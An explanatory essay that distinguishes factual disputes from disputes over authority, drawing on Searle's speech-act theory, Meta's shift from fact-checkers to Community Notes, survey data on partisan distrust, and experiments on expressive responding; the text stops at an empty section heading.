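# Disputes over who may declare facts and disputes over the facts themselves

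## What is the difference between disputing a fact and disputing who may declare it?

A factual dispute is a disagreement about whether a claim is true, while an authority dispute is about whose verdict should count. Distrust of fact-checkers can involve either. A fact-checker is a person or organisation that publishes verdicts on whether public claims are true. PolitiFact, an American example, picks a statement by a politician or a post that is spreading online, reports on it, and publishes an article with a rating such as "False" or "Mostly True". Many Americans distrust fact-checkers, particularly on the political right. They may disagree with people who trust fact-checkers about the facts themselves, but a person can also reject a fact-checker while agreeing with everything it found. In politics, the two kinds of dispute are often hard to tell apart.

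On 2 June 2010 Armando Galarraga, a pitcher for the Detroit Tigers, had put out 26 Cleveland batters in a row. One more would have given him a perfect game, in which no opposing batter reaches base; the major leagues had seen only 20. The next batter hit a soft ground ball, and the throw to first base beat him, but the umpire, Jim Joyce, called the batter safe. Joyce later said he had got it wrong. As ESPN's *Selig won't reverse call* reported, baseball's commissioner, Bud Selig, said there was "no dispute" that the game should have ended differently, but the call stood. Michigan's governor then proclaimed that Galarraga had pitched a perfect game. She was right about the play, but her proclamation did not change the record book.

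By then the umpire, the commissioner and the governor all agreed about what had happened at first base, but they disagreed about whether the ruling should stand. When ESPN The Magazine polled 100 players anonymously, 86% backed Selig's refusal to overturn a call that Joyce had admitted was wrong.

The philosopher John Searle had described this kind of call in 1975 in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, which sorts the things people do by speaking, partly by whether the words have to match the world or the world has to match the words. He borrowed an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he takes. At the exit the two lists are identical. If the man actually took pork chops and both lists have bacon, the detective can fix the mistake by correcting his list, but the shopper can't. Assertions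 are like the detective's list, because when they don't match the world, the words are wrong. A declaration, such as "You're fired" or "I appoint you chairman", makes itself true when the right person says it within the right institution.

Searle noticed that umpires and judges make factual claims and rulings in the same act. "You are out" is a claim about what happened at the base, and it can be false. It is also a ruling, and if it survives any appeal, the runner is out "for baseball purposes" regardless of what happened. Searle called such acts "representative declarations", using "representative" for assertions and similar acts, and wrote their structure as Dᵣ ↓↕ B(p). The single arrow marks words that have to fit the world, the double arrow marks words that also bring the world into line with them, B is the speaker's belief, and p is the content of the call. The formula includes belief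 because an umpire can lie in making a call, whereas a head of state cannot lie in declaring war. Joyce was honest, since he believed his call, but not truthful, since the call was false.

According to Searle, such acts exist because someone has to end the argument before the next step can follow, such as retiring the side or sending the prisoner home or to jail. Institutions therefore need "an authority to lay down a decision as to what the facts are".

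### What a fact-check does on a platform

Facebook, whose parent company is now Meta, launched a partnership with outside fact-checkers in December 2016, after widespread criticism of its role in that year's elections. Sanders and Catalanello (2025), in *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact*, describe the procedure from a founding partner's perspective. Meta's systems flagged suspicious posts. The fact-checkers chose which to check by their own editorial standards, researched the claims using primary sources, interviews and public data, and rated them. Meta then added a warning label with a link to the article, notified people who had shared the post, and reduced its distribution. It also used AI to find similar posts and attach the same fact-check. Users could appeal a rating. The fact-checkers could not remove posts, and Meta exempted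 politicians' speech from the start.

Such an episode contains an assertion (the article), a verdict (the rating) and a penalty (the label and the lost reach). A "False" rating on PolitiFact's own website has no more force than any other journalist's assertion, and readers may dismiss it. The same rating inside Meta's programme worked much like Joyce's call. The post was false for Facebook's purposes unless an appeal succeeded, and its reach fell whether or not the fact-checker was right. Meta gave the rating this extra force by writing the rules and imposing the penalty.

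A person can dispute a factual assertion, the verdict on it, or what a platform does with that verdict, while accepting the other two. Suppose a post states that a city closed half its libraries last year, and a fact-checker counts four closures out of ten and rates the post "False". A librarian who counts five is disputing the assertion. Another reader may accept the count of four but think "False" is an unreasonable rating for a post that was nearly right. *The Art of the (Platform) Deal*, a 2025 commentary on Meta's decision, cites a more general version of this complaint from the academics Uscinski and Butler, who argue that fact-checkers force political speech into a choice between true and false. A third reader may accept both the count and the rating but think that no company should hide a post for such an error. Conservative critics have long called fact-checking censorship. To the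 extent that they mean lost reach, they are objecting to what Meta did with the verdict. Neil Brown, president of the institute that owns PolitiFact, made roughly this point when he told Sanders and Catalanello that "Meta always held the cards".

### "They are wrong", "they are biased", "it is not for them to say"

People who reject the fact-checkers themselves may have any of these complaints in mind, and often voice them together. Each complaint requires different evidence.

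Someone who says "They are wrong" about a particular verdict is disputing a fact. If the verdict is about the number of libraries, counting them again settles the dispute.

Calling fact-checkers biased is a claim about a pattern in their work. In 2019, most Republicans told the Pew Research Center that fact-checkers favour one side. This perceived bias does not by itself imply that any given verdict is wrong. A fact-checker who examined only one party's statements could be right every time and still be grossly unfair, just as a traffic officer who stops only red cars may never stop a driver who wasn't speeding. Testing for bias means looking at which claims fact-checkers choose and how strictly they rate each side. A lopsided tally of "False" ratings is not enough evidence because, as Indicator's *Zuck chucks fact checkers to cosplay as Elon Musk* pointed out, enforcement can fall more heavily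 on one side because that side shares more misinformation. Judging whether the tally is fair therefore requires knowing how often each side gets things wrong, which somebody also has to judge.

Someone who objects that "it is not for them to say" thinks that fact-checkers lack legitimacy, meaning acceptance that a body is the right one to decide even when one disagrees with its decision. The reason may be that nobody elected the fact-checkers, that a technology company paid them, or that adults can make up their own minds. These objections would remain even if every verdict were correct, so a defender has to argue about the fact-checkers' standing instead. The defender can point to the appeals process, the published sources, or the code of practice of the International Fact-Checking Network, whose signatories commit to non-partisanship and an open method.

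The two complaints are logically separate, but in people's minds each reinforces the other. Someone who believes that fact-checkers keep making errors in one direction will conclude that they are biased, and most of us think a biased judge has lost the right to judge. A league would remove an umpire who had bet on the game even if replays showed that every call was right. So a person who says "it is not for them to say" may believe this because of errors he thinks he saw. Asking what would change his mind is a fair way to find out.

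### Agreeing with the claim, rejecting the judge

Setting the bias complaint aside for a moment, the fact and the judge can combine in four ways.

| | Accepts the judge | Rejects the judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Agrees with what the judge asserts** | A driver knows that she was speeding and pays the fine. | A neighbour scolds a boy for lying. His mother knows that he lied, and tells the neighbour to leave it to her. |
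| **Disagrees with it** | A tennis player is sure that her shot was in, hears the umpire call it out, and plays the next point. | A man gets a penalty notice from a private car park. He insists that he left on time and that the company has no business fining anyone. |

Like the tennis player, Galarraga's colleagues thought the right person had made the wrong call. The mother's counterpart in fact-checking would be a voter who knows the post about the libraries was false and still wants the fact-checkers gone.

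A survey that measures only whether people trust fact-checkers does not distinguish the mother from the man in the car park. If most people who distrust fact-checkers resemble the mother, the two parties agree on more facts than their quarrels suggest. If most resemble the man, partisans do believe different facts, and their hostility to fact-checkers may be little more than a consequence of that. The mother's case may not carry over easily to politics, though, because she has her own evidence that the boy lied, and readers of a fact-check about a vaccine or a budget seldom have anything comparable.

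### Why Meta dropped its fact-checkers

On 7 January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, where it had ten partners. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) explained that fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had "destroyed more trust than they've created". He was complaining about bias and its effect on the audience, and named no verdict that was false. Sanders (2025), in *Meta breaks up with fact-checkers. Here’s how it affects PolitiFact*, observed that he also gave no examples or data to show bias, and Indicator noted that Meta had eight years of data on the programme to draw on. Zuckerberg did talk a good deal about mistakes, and warned that wrongly censoring even 1% of posts would affect millions of people, but he was referring to Meta's moderation systems in general.

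The public record of the programme is thin and comes from Meta. In 2021 the company reported that 63% of surveyed users who had seen the warning screens thought Meta applied them fairly. *The Art of the (Platform) Deal* cites a report Meta made under European Union law, according to which fact-checkers' ratings had led to the demotion of 13,876,973 pieces of content in the EU and Meta had reversed 1,849 of those demotions, about one in 7,500. This low reversal rate is only partly reassuring, because it does not reflect objections from users who never appealed, covers only the EU, and does not show which claims the fact-checkers chose to examine.

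Still, an argument from lost trust does not depend on any verdict being false. If an umpire's job is to end arguments, an umpire whom half the players consider partisan is failing at it even when every call is right, and the league has a reason to replace him. Similarly, Zuckerberg could have accepted every PolitiFact rating as correct and kept his conclusion. But his argument does need evidence that the fact-checkers lost trust through their own conduct and not because politicians attacked them, and he supplied none.

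The stated reason may also not have been the real one. Donald Trump, then president-elect, had threatened to send Zuckerberg to prison. When a reporter asked whether the announcement was a response to such threats, Trump said "Probably, yeah". *The Art of the (Platform) Deal* interprets the whole decision as a bargain for political favour. If that is right, the announcement is poor evidence of what was wrong with the fact-checkers, though it is still a fair example of how people complain about them.

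### What replaced them

Community Notes is a system in which users write corrections to posts and other users' ratings decide which ones appear. Meta took the model and its open-source algorithm from the social network X. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a 2026 opinion by the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, describes how Meta's version works. Contributors must be over 18 and have an account more than six months old. They write notes, each with a supporting link, and rate one another's notes "helpful" or "not helpful". The algorithm uses past ratings to calculate which contributors usually disagree with each other. Meta publishes a note only if enough contributors who usually disagree find it helpful and it breaks none of the platform's rules. The algorithm has no information about anyone's politics. It finds whatever division best explains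 the ratings, which could in principle be over a football star.

A published note appears as a banner under the post. The post keeps its reach and its author gets no strike. Contributors may also annotate opinions and politicians' posts, neither of which the fact-checking programme checked.

When Meta replaced fact-checks with notes, it changed several things at once. Users took over from professionals, and the penalty for flagged posts ended. Raters also judge whether a note is helpful rather than whether a claim is accurate, and a partisan may find an accurate note unhelpful. If people resent notes less than they resented fact-checks, any of these changes might be the reason.

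The power to decide did not go away. Keeping a note hidden is also a decision, and it is the usual one on X. The Oversight Board cites one study in which only 8.3% of proposed notes were published, and another in which 74% of the misleading posts with an accurate proposed note never displayed it. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calls this a veto for partisans. The "users" who write the notes are changing too. Mündges cites Indicator's finding that eight AI contributors wrote just over half of all visible notes on X in the first three weeks of May 2026.

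Whether notes cover the same posts that fact-checkers did depends on what you count. Meta says it now labels twice as many American posts a day as it did under the old programme. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025 and found notes on 3.0% of them, compared with 20.5% for X. Both can be true if contributors annotate different posts from the ones professionals would pick, which seems the most likely explanation.

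Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), the company hopes that notes will end the need for its fact-checking programme there, but it has given no timeline. In its *Statement on Meta’s Community Notes testing in 16 Latin American countries* (2026), the Oversight Board urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement, partly because notes often rely on fact-checks. *The Art of the (Platform) Deal* cites a count in which fact-checks are the third most common source in notes on X, after Wikipedia and other X posts. In those notes, fact-checkers provide evidence but no longer issue the verdict. A reader who would have dismissed PolitiFact's label may now accept its finding, because other users present it to him and he doesn't have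 to accept PolitiFact's authority to judge.

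## What do surveys about distrust of fact-checkers actually ask?

Surveys are the obvious way to find out how many people reject fact-checkers but accept their findings. The best-known figure comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which ran a survey between 19 February and 4 March 2019. It asked people about the fact-checking that "news outlets and other organizations" do, and whether it usually treats every side fairly or favours one. According to *Republicans far more likely than Democrats to say fact-checkers tend to favor* (Walker and Gottfried, 2019), 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats said that fact-checkers favour one side. Among all adults, 48% gave that answer and 50% said that fact-checkers deal fairly with all sides.

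This question can detect only the complaint "they are biased", not the other two, "they are wrong" and "it is not for them to say". Pew didn't ask about any particular verdict, so a Republican who thinks that PolitiFact gets its ratings right but goes easy on Democrats gives the same answer as one who thinks the ratings are wrong. Pew also didn't ask whether fact-checkers should have any say over what people read, so someone who thinks they are even-handed but should have no such say would have answered "fairly" and counted as satisfied.

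Pew also did not ask which side fact-checkers favour, so the 29% of Democrats may not all share the Republicans' complaint. Some may think that fact-checkers are too kind to Republicans.

### Fact-checkers compared with the news

In the same survey, Pew asked about news organisations' coverage of political and social issues, offering the same two answers. 89% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats said "favor one side", so both parties thought better of fact-checkers than of news organisations. Since 70% of Republicans had said this of fact-checkers, at least 19% accused news organisations of favouritism but not fact-checkers. The gap between the parties was wider for fact-checkers (41 points, against 32 for news organisations) because Democrats' answers about the two differed more than Republicans' did.

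These figures suggest that fact-checkers don't provoke a special hostility. Since 70% and 89% add up to 159%, at least 59% of Republicans must have made the accusation against both fact-checkers and the press. For many of them, suspicion of fact-checkers is probably part of a wider suspicion of the press. Pew's wording may have encouraged this by grouping newspapers that run fact-checks with specialist groups such as PolitiFact.

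### A question nobody seems to have repeated

Pew appears never to have asked the 2019 question again. Two days after Meta announced that it would drop its American fact-checkers, Pew Research Center's *Meta to change its fact-checking policy* (2025) listed relevant findings from 2023 and 2024 surveys on other subjects. One was that 81% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans wanted technology companies to restrict false information online, even if that limited freedom of information. Pew Research Center (2025) asked about restrictions on false information again between 24 February and 2 March. Stray and Sneider (2025), in *Meta Dropped Fact-Checking Because of Politics*, still had to use the 2019 figure as evidence that fact-checkers had lost conservatives' trust.

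The finding that 70% of Republicans think fact-checkers are biased is now more than seven years old, and Republican opinion of the press has changed considerably in that time. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026) tracks the share of people who have at least some trust in what national news organisations tell them. Among Republicans and independents who lean Republican, that share was 35% in June 2021, 53% in March 2025 and 50% in September 2026, although Pew has changed the wording over the years. Opinion of fact-checkers may have changed in the same way or quite differently, so the 70% figure can't establish what Republicans think of them now.

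Pew came close to the subject again in a survey of 4,708 adults on 16–22 June 2020, soon after Twitter had begun to label posts by President Trump. Roll Call's *Republicans dislike social media fact-checking, Democrats welcome it, survey says* reported that 73% of Democrats approved of social media companies labelling elected officials' posts as inaccurate or misleading, while 71% of Republicans disapproved. The split is nearly the same as in 2019, but this time the companies were doing the judging. A Republican could disapprove because he expected the labels to be wrong or to land mostly on his own party, or because he didn't think a company should annotate a president. Pew also asked how confident people were that the companies could tell which posts deserved a label. Republicans were far more likely than Democrats to have no confidence at all, which could again mean that they expected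 incompetence or favouritism.

### The polls of January 2025

Meta's announcement prompted several polls in January 2025. The polling firm TIPP questioned 1,424 adults on 8–10 January for Issues & Insights' *Will Meta’s Shift Away From ‘Fact-Checking’ Social Media Boost Free Speech?* (2025). YouGov's *Social Media and Free Speech* (2025) covers 1,156 adult citizens, interviewed on 8–12 January, and The Economist/YouGov (2025) polled 1,558 on 12–14 January. Boston University's *Across parties, Americans accept removal of false health info* (2025) reports an online survey of 1,003 people on 15 and 16 January. In The Hill's *We need content moderation*, the MIT researchers David Rand and Cameron Martel described their own poll of nearly 1,000 people that month.

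| Poll | Question | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues & Insights | Do you agree that Meta's decision "will positively impact free speech on its platforms"? | 43% agree | 36% | 55% |
| YouGov | Are social media companies "fair in applying the rules for fact checking and censorship", or biased? | 57% biased | 54% | 59% |
| The Economist/YouGov | "Do you support or oppose social media companies fact-checking posts on their platforms?" | 65% support | – | – |
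| Boston University | If posts spread unverified information about public health, is it acceptable for platforms "to rely upon independent fact-checking organizations to verify the content"? | 63% agree | 73% | 55% |
| The Hill | Should posts that independent fact-checkers judge false carry a "false information" label, with links to correct information? | 83% support | – | 63% |

The last two rows are about legitimacy, or something close to it, because respondents had to say whether fact-checkers may do a certain job. Most Republicans said yes, which the 2019 figure alone would not have predicted. If 70% of Republicans still thought in 2025 that fact-checkers favour one side, Boston University's 55% would mean that at least 25% accept fact-checkers they consider biased. This calculation combines two surveys taken six years apart, so it proves little, but it suggests that perceived bias and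 lack of legitimacy should not be treated as one attitude. Boston University's wording also made it easy to agree, because it asked about health, which is less partisan than elections or immigration, and about checking a post without any penalty for it.

In the YouGov row, Republicans and Democrats gave nearly the same answer about bias, but for opposite reasons. YouGov also asked which party social media outlets favour. Among Republicans, 50% said Democrats and 5% said Republicans. Among Democrats, 31% said Republicans and 7% said Democrats. Pew's 2019 question can't rule out the same difference in reasons for the Democrats in its 29%.

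YouGov also listed "political bias among fact-checkers" among the possible problems with social media, and 37% of respondents called it very serious. The wording presupposes that the bias exists. Respondents who see no bias have to answer "not a problem", the same answer as those who see plenty of bias but don't mind it.

People can believe that ending fact-checks will help free speech and still think the fact-checkers were accurate and fair, as some of the 36% of Democrats who agreed presumably did. Issues & Insights, an opinion site that has had its own dispute with Google over an article's "unreliable and harmful claims", concluded that Americans disliked the "faux objectivity" of outside fact-checkers, but none of its three questions was about objectivity. Besides the free-speech question, it asked whether Community Notes would work better than the old system (26% said yes, 34% no and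 40% were unsure) and whether people would use Meta's platforms more.

Several of these pollsters also told respondents that the post in question was false. Boston University found that 61% of Republicans would let platforms remove posts that spread "inaccurate information about a public health issue", more than would let fact-checkers verify such posts. When YouGov asked for the best response to "false information", 31% of Republicans chose deleting the post, 21% chose adding context from independent fact-checkers, and only 14% wanted no action. The preference for deletion seems odd, since Republican leaders complain of censorship. Respondents may be picturing a post they themselves know to be false, which could be deleted without asking fact-checkers to judge it. If so, the pattern fits a dispute over who may declare facts. The evidence is weak, though, because Democrats also chose deletion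 more often than context (42% to 36%), and people may think that deletion works better.

Rand and Martel came closest to isolating legitimacy. They asked who should evaluate whether posts are false: independent fact-checkers, users, both together, or neither. About 39% chose fact-checkers alone, 40% chose both, and 8% chose users alone (11% among Republicans), which leaves roughly 13% for "neither". Here, people who thought nobody should decide could say so, but others might have chosen "neither" because they expected any judge to be biased.

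None of these pollsters asked whether fact-checkers get things wrong, or showed respondents a verdict and asked whether it was correct. Some questions about the media mention accuracy, but they combine it with fairness. YouGov, for example, has asked how much people trust the media "to state the facts fully, accurately, and fairly", and 35% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats said they had no trust at all. Someone who thinks reporters are accurate but unfair has no good way to answer that question.

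### What two percentages cannot tell you

Pew found that 70% of Republicans call fact-checkers biased. Suppose a separate survey asked about one verdict and found that 30% of Republicans rejected it, a figure invented for this example. The two results would not show that the people who rejected the verdict also see fact-checkers as biased.

If 70 of 100 Republicans call fact-checkers biased and 30 reject the verdict, the share who do both could be anywhere from 0% to 30%. It is 30% if everyone who rejects the verdict also calls fact-checkers biased, and 0% if none of them do. The 0% case would be strange, because everyone who sees bias would accept the verdict and everyone else would reject it, but the percentages allow it. In general, if a share *a* of a group holds one opinion and a share *b* holds another, the share that holds both is between max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and min(*a*, *b*).

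The next table keeps the share who call fact-checkers biased at 70% and varies how many reject the verdict.

| Reject the verdict | Call fact-checkers biased and reject the verdict | Call fact-checkers biased but do not reject the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0–10% | 60–70% |
| 30% | 0–30% | 40–70% |
| 50% | 20–50% | 20–50% |
| 70% | 40–70% | 0–30% |

Only the last column matters for the dispute over authority. It contains people like the mother who knew her son had lied and still told the neighbour to keep out of it, along with some who are undecided about the verdict. If only 30% of Republicans reject a typical verdict, at least 40% of them must be in this column. If 70% reject it, the column might be empty. Estimating the size of this group therefore requires knowing how often Republicans reject particular verdicts, which the polls about fact-checkers don't measure.

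Even the exact overlap would not show which opinion came first, the distrust of the fact-checkers or the disagreement with their verdict.

### What makes information count as factual

Pollsters can also ask people what persuades them that something is a fact, without mentioning fact-checkers. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, took this approach in a survey of 1,036 adults between 29 July and 10 August 2026. Nearly all of them answered online, and they belonged to a panel that NORC recruits to represent American households. AP-NORC puts the margin of sampling error at 4.1 percentage points.

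The pollsters listed twelve characteristics and asked how likely people were to consider information factual if it had each one. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), the shares who answered "extremely" or "very" likely were:

| Characteristic | Share |
|---|---|
| It is based in data | 60% |
| Scientists have verified it | 49% |
| An academic institution has verified it | 39% |
| It comes from a non-partisan source | 39% |
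| The media have verified it | 17% |
| It comes from someone the respondent agrees with politically | 12% |

Respondents chose data most often, and data are evidence, while scientists, universities and the media are judges. Between 2020 and 2026, the share who would accept verification by scientists fell from 63% to 49%. The share who would accept data fell from 66% to 60%, and the share who would accept verification by an academic institution fell from 43% to 39%, though these two smaller changes may be partly sampling error. In a separate question, 71% said that an explanation of how someone gathered the information was extremely or very important to them. Most of this is what one would expect if people had grown tired of authorities but still cared about facts. However, universities are authorities too, and acceptance of them fell about as little as acceptance of data.

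These answers are also self-reported, and most of us would like to think that we follow the data. Few readers ever open a dataset, so "based in data" often means that someone they trust told them it was, and their judgment still depends on whom they trust. The 12% figure for political agreement also understates its influence, because another 50% said they were moderately likely to consider such information factual. Only 37% said they were not too likely or not at all likely to.

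AP-NORC did not include fact-checkers in the list, and it is hard to say how they would have ranked. A typical fact-check relies on data, is written by journalists, and comes from an organisation that calls itself non-partisan. It could rank near the top or bottom of the table, depending on which of these a reader notices. A Republican who values non-partisan sources and believes that PolitiFact is partisan applies his own standard correctly when he dismisses it, even if he is wrong about PolitiFact.

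### Asking people about other people

Two further questions seem to be directly about whether Americans disagree about facts. AP-NORC asked whether political division in the United States is more a result of Americans "having different beliefs about how to address major problems facing the country" or "relying on different facts" about those problems. In 2026, 54% chose beliefs and 43% chose facts, compared with 60% and 37% in 2019. Republicans in the 2026 survey chose beliefs by 62% to 36%, while Democrats chose facts by 52% to 48%.

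Pew has asked whether Republican and Democratic voters disagree only about plans and policies or also "cannot agree on basic facts." It surveyed 9,482 adults in March 2025, and Shearer (2025), in *Most Americans say Republican and Democratic voters cannot agree on basic facts*, reported that 80% said voters also cannot agree on basic facts, including 83% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans (both with leaners). The share has hardly changed since 2016, when 81% said the same of Trump's and Clinton's supporters. It was nearly eight in ten in 2018, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans and Democrats agree*.

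These figures measure what people think of others, though journalists could easily mistake them for proof that partisans believe different facts. Four in five Americans could believe that the parties cannot agree on basic facts even if both parties would give identical answers to every factual question. The belief could equally be correct. People form it partly from politicians and the news, where they see the most combative members of the other party and seldom its average voter.

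Pew's respondents also seem to have had a loose idea of what a "basic fact" is. Among those who said the parties cannot agree, 67% said a major reason was that voters interpret the same information differently, and 53% said a major reason was that they get different information. Two people who read the same unemployment figure and argue over whether it is good news agree on the fact in the ordinary sense. Shearer also reported that 40% named both reasons, so 27% blamed interpretation without also blaming different information. The 67% and 53% alone would have allowed an overlap anywhere from 20% to 53%, but Pew could report the actual figure because the same people had answered both parts. Nobody seems to have reported the equivalent overlap for bias and verdicts.

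Few people think their own facts are wrong. AP-NORC found that 77% of adults say they rely on facts more than values when they think about climate change, and 76% say so about the economy.

### Questions that would separate the objections

To tell the three objections apart, a pollster would have to ask the same respondents all of the following questions, in roughly this order.

1. *How likely is it that this claim is true, from 0 to 100?* The pollster asks this about a dozen or so claims by politicians of both parties, some true and some false, all of which fact-checkers have already rated. Nobody mentions the ratings. The answers are blind ratings, meaning judgements of a claim made without being told what any fact-checker said about it, and each one records a credence, which is how probable someone takes a claim to be.
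2. *A fact-checker rated this claim "False". Is that rating correct?*
3. *Do fact-checkers check both parties equally often, and judge them by the same standard? If not, which party do they favour?*
4. *Suppose a fact-checker's ratings were always accurate and it treated both parties alike. Should social media companies use its ratings?*
5. *Suppose a fact-checker has labelled a post and you think the label is wrong. Should the label stay unless an appeal succeeds?*
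6. *If a post is false, should the company label it, show it to fewer people, remove it, or leave it alone?*

The survey has to present the claims first, because respondents who have just complained about fact-checkers may guess what the fact-checkers said and answer against them. The blind ratings will show which respondents dispute the facts. If a respondent gives a claim a 5% chance of being true and then calls the "False" rating incorrect, the fact-checker's name has probably changed her answer, although she may only think "False" was too harsh. A respondent who reports favouritism but would accept an accurate and even-handed fact-checker is objecting to bias, while one who would refuse even that fact-checker is objecting to its authority. The question about a mistaken label tests whether respondents see a fact-checker as legitimate even when it is wrong, as the baseball players saw Joyce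 when they thought his call was wrong but wanted it to stand. The last question identifies people who object to the penalty.

Some respondents would refuse to imagine an unbiased fact-checker, and their answers to the fourth question would be hard to interpret. A more serious problem is that the design relies on people reporting what they believe about the claims. A Republican who privately doubts something Trump said may still tell a pollster it is true because he wants to support his side, and a Democrat may do the same for a Democratic president.

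## Do Republicans and Democrats believe different facts, or only say so?

Polls regularly find that Republicans and Democrats answer factual questions differently. Marietta and Barker (2019), in *One Nation, Two Realities*, argue that people believe the answers they give. If so, much of the hostility to fact-checkers may come from disagreement about the facts themselves.

### How values could shape perceived facts

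The political scientists Marietta and Barker argue that people project their values onto the facts, partly because they accept evidence that suits them and look for flaws in evidence that doesn't. They had first suspected that politicians and partisan media mislead people, but came to blame ordinary psychology instead.

Values also affect what people look for. Someone who cares most about oppression will ask of any event whether the strong are hurting the weak, while someone who cares most about security will ask whether anybody is in danger. Marietta and Barker call this habit of questioning "intuitive epistemology". Oppression and danger are both common, so each person keeps finding what she looks for. After some years, one thinks racism is everywhere and the other thinks crime is, without either having had to believe a false report.

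*Fact-checking can't do much when people's "dueling facts" are driven by values* (Nieman Lab, 2019) draws mainly on national surveys from between 2013 and 2017. It reports that the best predictor of whether someone saw racism as common and influential was how highly that person ranked compassion against values such as rugged individualism. This ranking predicted the answer better than party, ideology, media habits or the person's own race. The false belief that vaccines cause autism was equally common in both parties, and the people most likely to hold it were those most concerned with indecency and the degrading of sacred things.

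The effects were large on some subjects. According to Barker and Marietta's slides, *Factual Polarization*, left-wing identity and values made respondents an estimated 29 percentage points more likely to say that gun control works, while right-wing identity and values made them 33 points less likely. For the claim that immigrants take jobs, left-wing identity and values lowered the probability of agreement by 27 points, and right-wing identity and values raised it by 28. More educated respondents were more divided, which Marietta and Barker attribute to graduates being better at matching facts to their values. Liberal Democrats were as prone to matching facts to values as conservative Republicans, and more likely to express certainty that the evidence did not warrant.

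In an experiment before California's Democratic presidential primary in 2016, they and two colleagues showed voters evidence from PolitiFact that made Hillary Clinton look more honest. Her detractors mostly kept their opinion of her, but their opinion of fact-checkers fell sharply, especially among Republicans. Some of this distrust clearly arose after they saw the evidence, although people who were already suspicious of fact-checkers may have found the evidence easier to dismiss.

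All this makes a serious case that people believe different facts, but a weaker case that Republicans and Democrats do. In the vaccine example, beliefs differed by values but not by party. Perceptions could also shape values rather than the reverse, since someone who has seen a lot of racism has a reason to put compassion first. Many of the claims are also very broad. Whether gun control "works" depends on which laws are meant and what counts as working, so two people could give opposite answers while agreeing on every statistic. Fact-checkers usually rate narrower claims, such as how many libraries a city closed.

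People don't disagree about everything. The Concord Coalition's *Dueling Facts, Reinforcing Values* reports that 85% of respondents to Marietta's 2017 survey agreed that large amounts of debt can harm the economy, though the word "can" makes that claim easy to accept.

A more basic difficulty is that some respondents may not have meant what they said.

### Cheerleading and convenient guesses

Expressive responding means giving survey answers that are more partisan than one's perceptions. Political scientists explain it in two ways. One is deliberate misreporting, also called partisan cheerleading. Suppose that during Trump's presidency a pollster asks a Democrat whether unemployment has gone up. She may have read that it fell but say it rose because she doesn't want to make Trump look good.

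Or she may have no figure in mind and work out an answer on the spot. She quickly thinks of "Trump is bad for the economy" and of a cousin who lost his job, but not of the three regulars who have just found work. She says that unemployment rose, and believes it as she says it. Researchers call this congenial inference.

If the café owner is cheerleading, she already agrees with a fact-checker who says that unemployment fell, so any objection she has to him is about something else. If she is guessing, she sincerely disagrees with him, but she has held her opinion for only a few seconds. In both cases, the poll exaggerates how differently the parties have perceived the world.

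Small changes in wording can shift such answers. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2023), in *A Measurement Gap?*, describe a YouGov survey from July 2012 that asked whether unemployment had risen since the 2010 midterm elections. Some respondents read a reminder that Republicans had regained control of Congress in the midterms, and others read that Democrats had kept the Senate. The share who said that unemployment had risen was 14 points higher when the reminder named the opposing party. The reminders gave no information about unemployment, but they may have prompted cheerleading as well as guesses, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two accounts.

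### Paying people to be right

The most common test for expressive responding is to pay people for correct answers. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, set out why this should work in a simple model. A respondent has two possible answers, one of which flatters her party. Let *p* be her credence in the flattering answer, *c* the pleasure she takes in cheering for her party, and *I* the payment for being correct. She also values honesty, in proportion to how likely she thinks her answer is to be true. The flattering answer is then worth (1 + *I*)*p* + *c* to her, and the other answer is worth (1 + *I*)(1 − *p*). She gives the flattering one whenever

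*c* ≥ (1 + *I*)(1 − 2*p*).

Suppose a respondent thinks the flattering answer has a 30% chance of being true. Without payment, she gives it if *c* is at least 0.4. With a payment of *I* = 1, *c* has to be at least 0.8, so a respondent with *c* = 0.6 switches to the answer she believes. But if she has no idea which answer is right (*p* = 0.5), the threshold is zero whatever the payment, and she keeps giving the flattering answer because she expects to lose nothing by it. A gap that remains despite payment may therefore come from ignorance as well as from sincere disagreement. To identify respondents who didn't know the answer, Bullock and colleagues also paid for "don't know" responses.

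Bullock and colleagues ran two experiments. In October 2008, 419 Democrats and Republicans answered questions in an online survey, with 20 seconds for each. For about half of them, each correct answer earned an entry in a drawing for a $200 gift certificate, which the researchers valued at roughly 17 cents an answer. On a scale from 0 for the most Republican answer to 1 for the most Democratic, the gap between the parties was 0.118 without the incentive and 0.053 with it, a 55% reduction. In 2012 they repeated the experiment with 795 partisans from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Payments of ten cents to a dollar reduced the gap by 60%, from 0.145 to 0.058. When "don't know" also earned a smaller sum, respondents chose it 48% of the time, and the gap fell to 0.028, about 80% smaller than without payment.

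These reductions are large, but they result partly from how the data were analyzed. Bullock and colleagues counted only questions on which the parties already differed. In 2008 they used the unpaid group's answers both to pick those questions and as the baseline, so any gap that was large in that group by chance made payment seem more effective. In 2012 they placed every "don't know" at the same point on the scale for both parties. This made nearly half of the answers identical by definition, so the gap would be expected to halve, and it did. That is a reasonable way to treat people who have no belief, but it means this last drop is evidence of ignorance more than of cheerleading.

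Paying for correct answers has another weakness. Somebody has to decide which answer is correct, and respondents may not accept that authority. A Republican who thinks the official unemployment rate is rigged can earn the money only by guessing what the researchers believe, so his answer is weak evidence of his own view. Researchers have therefore looked for questions that respondents can answer without taking anyone's word.

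### Photographs, records and bets

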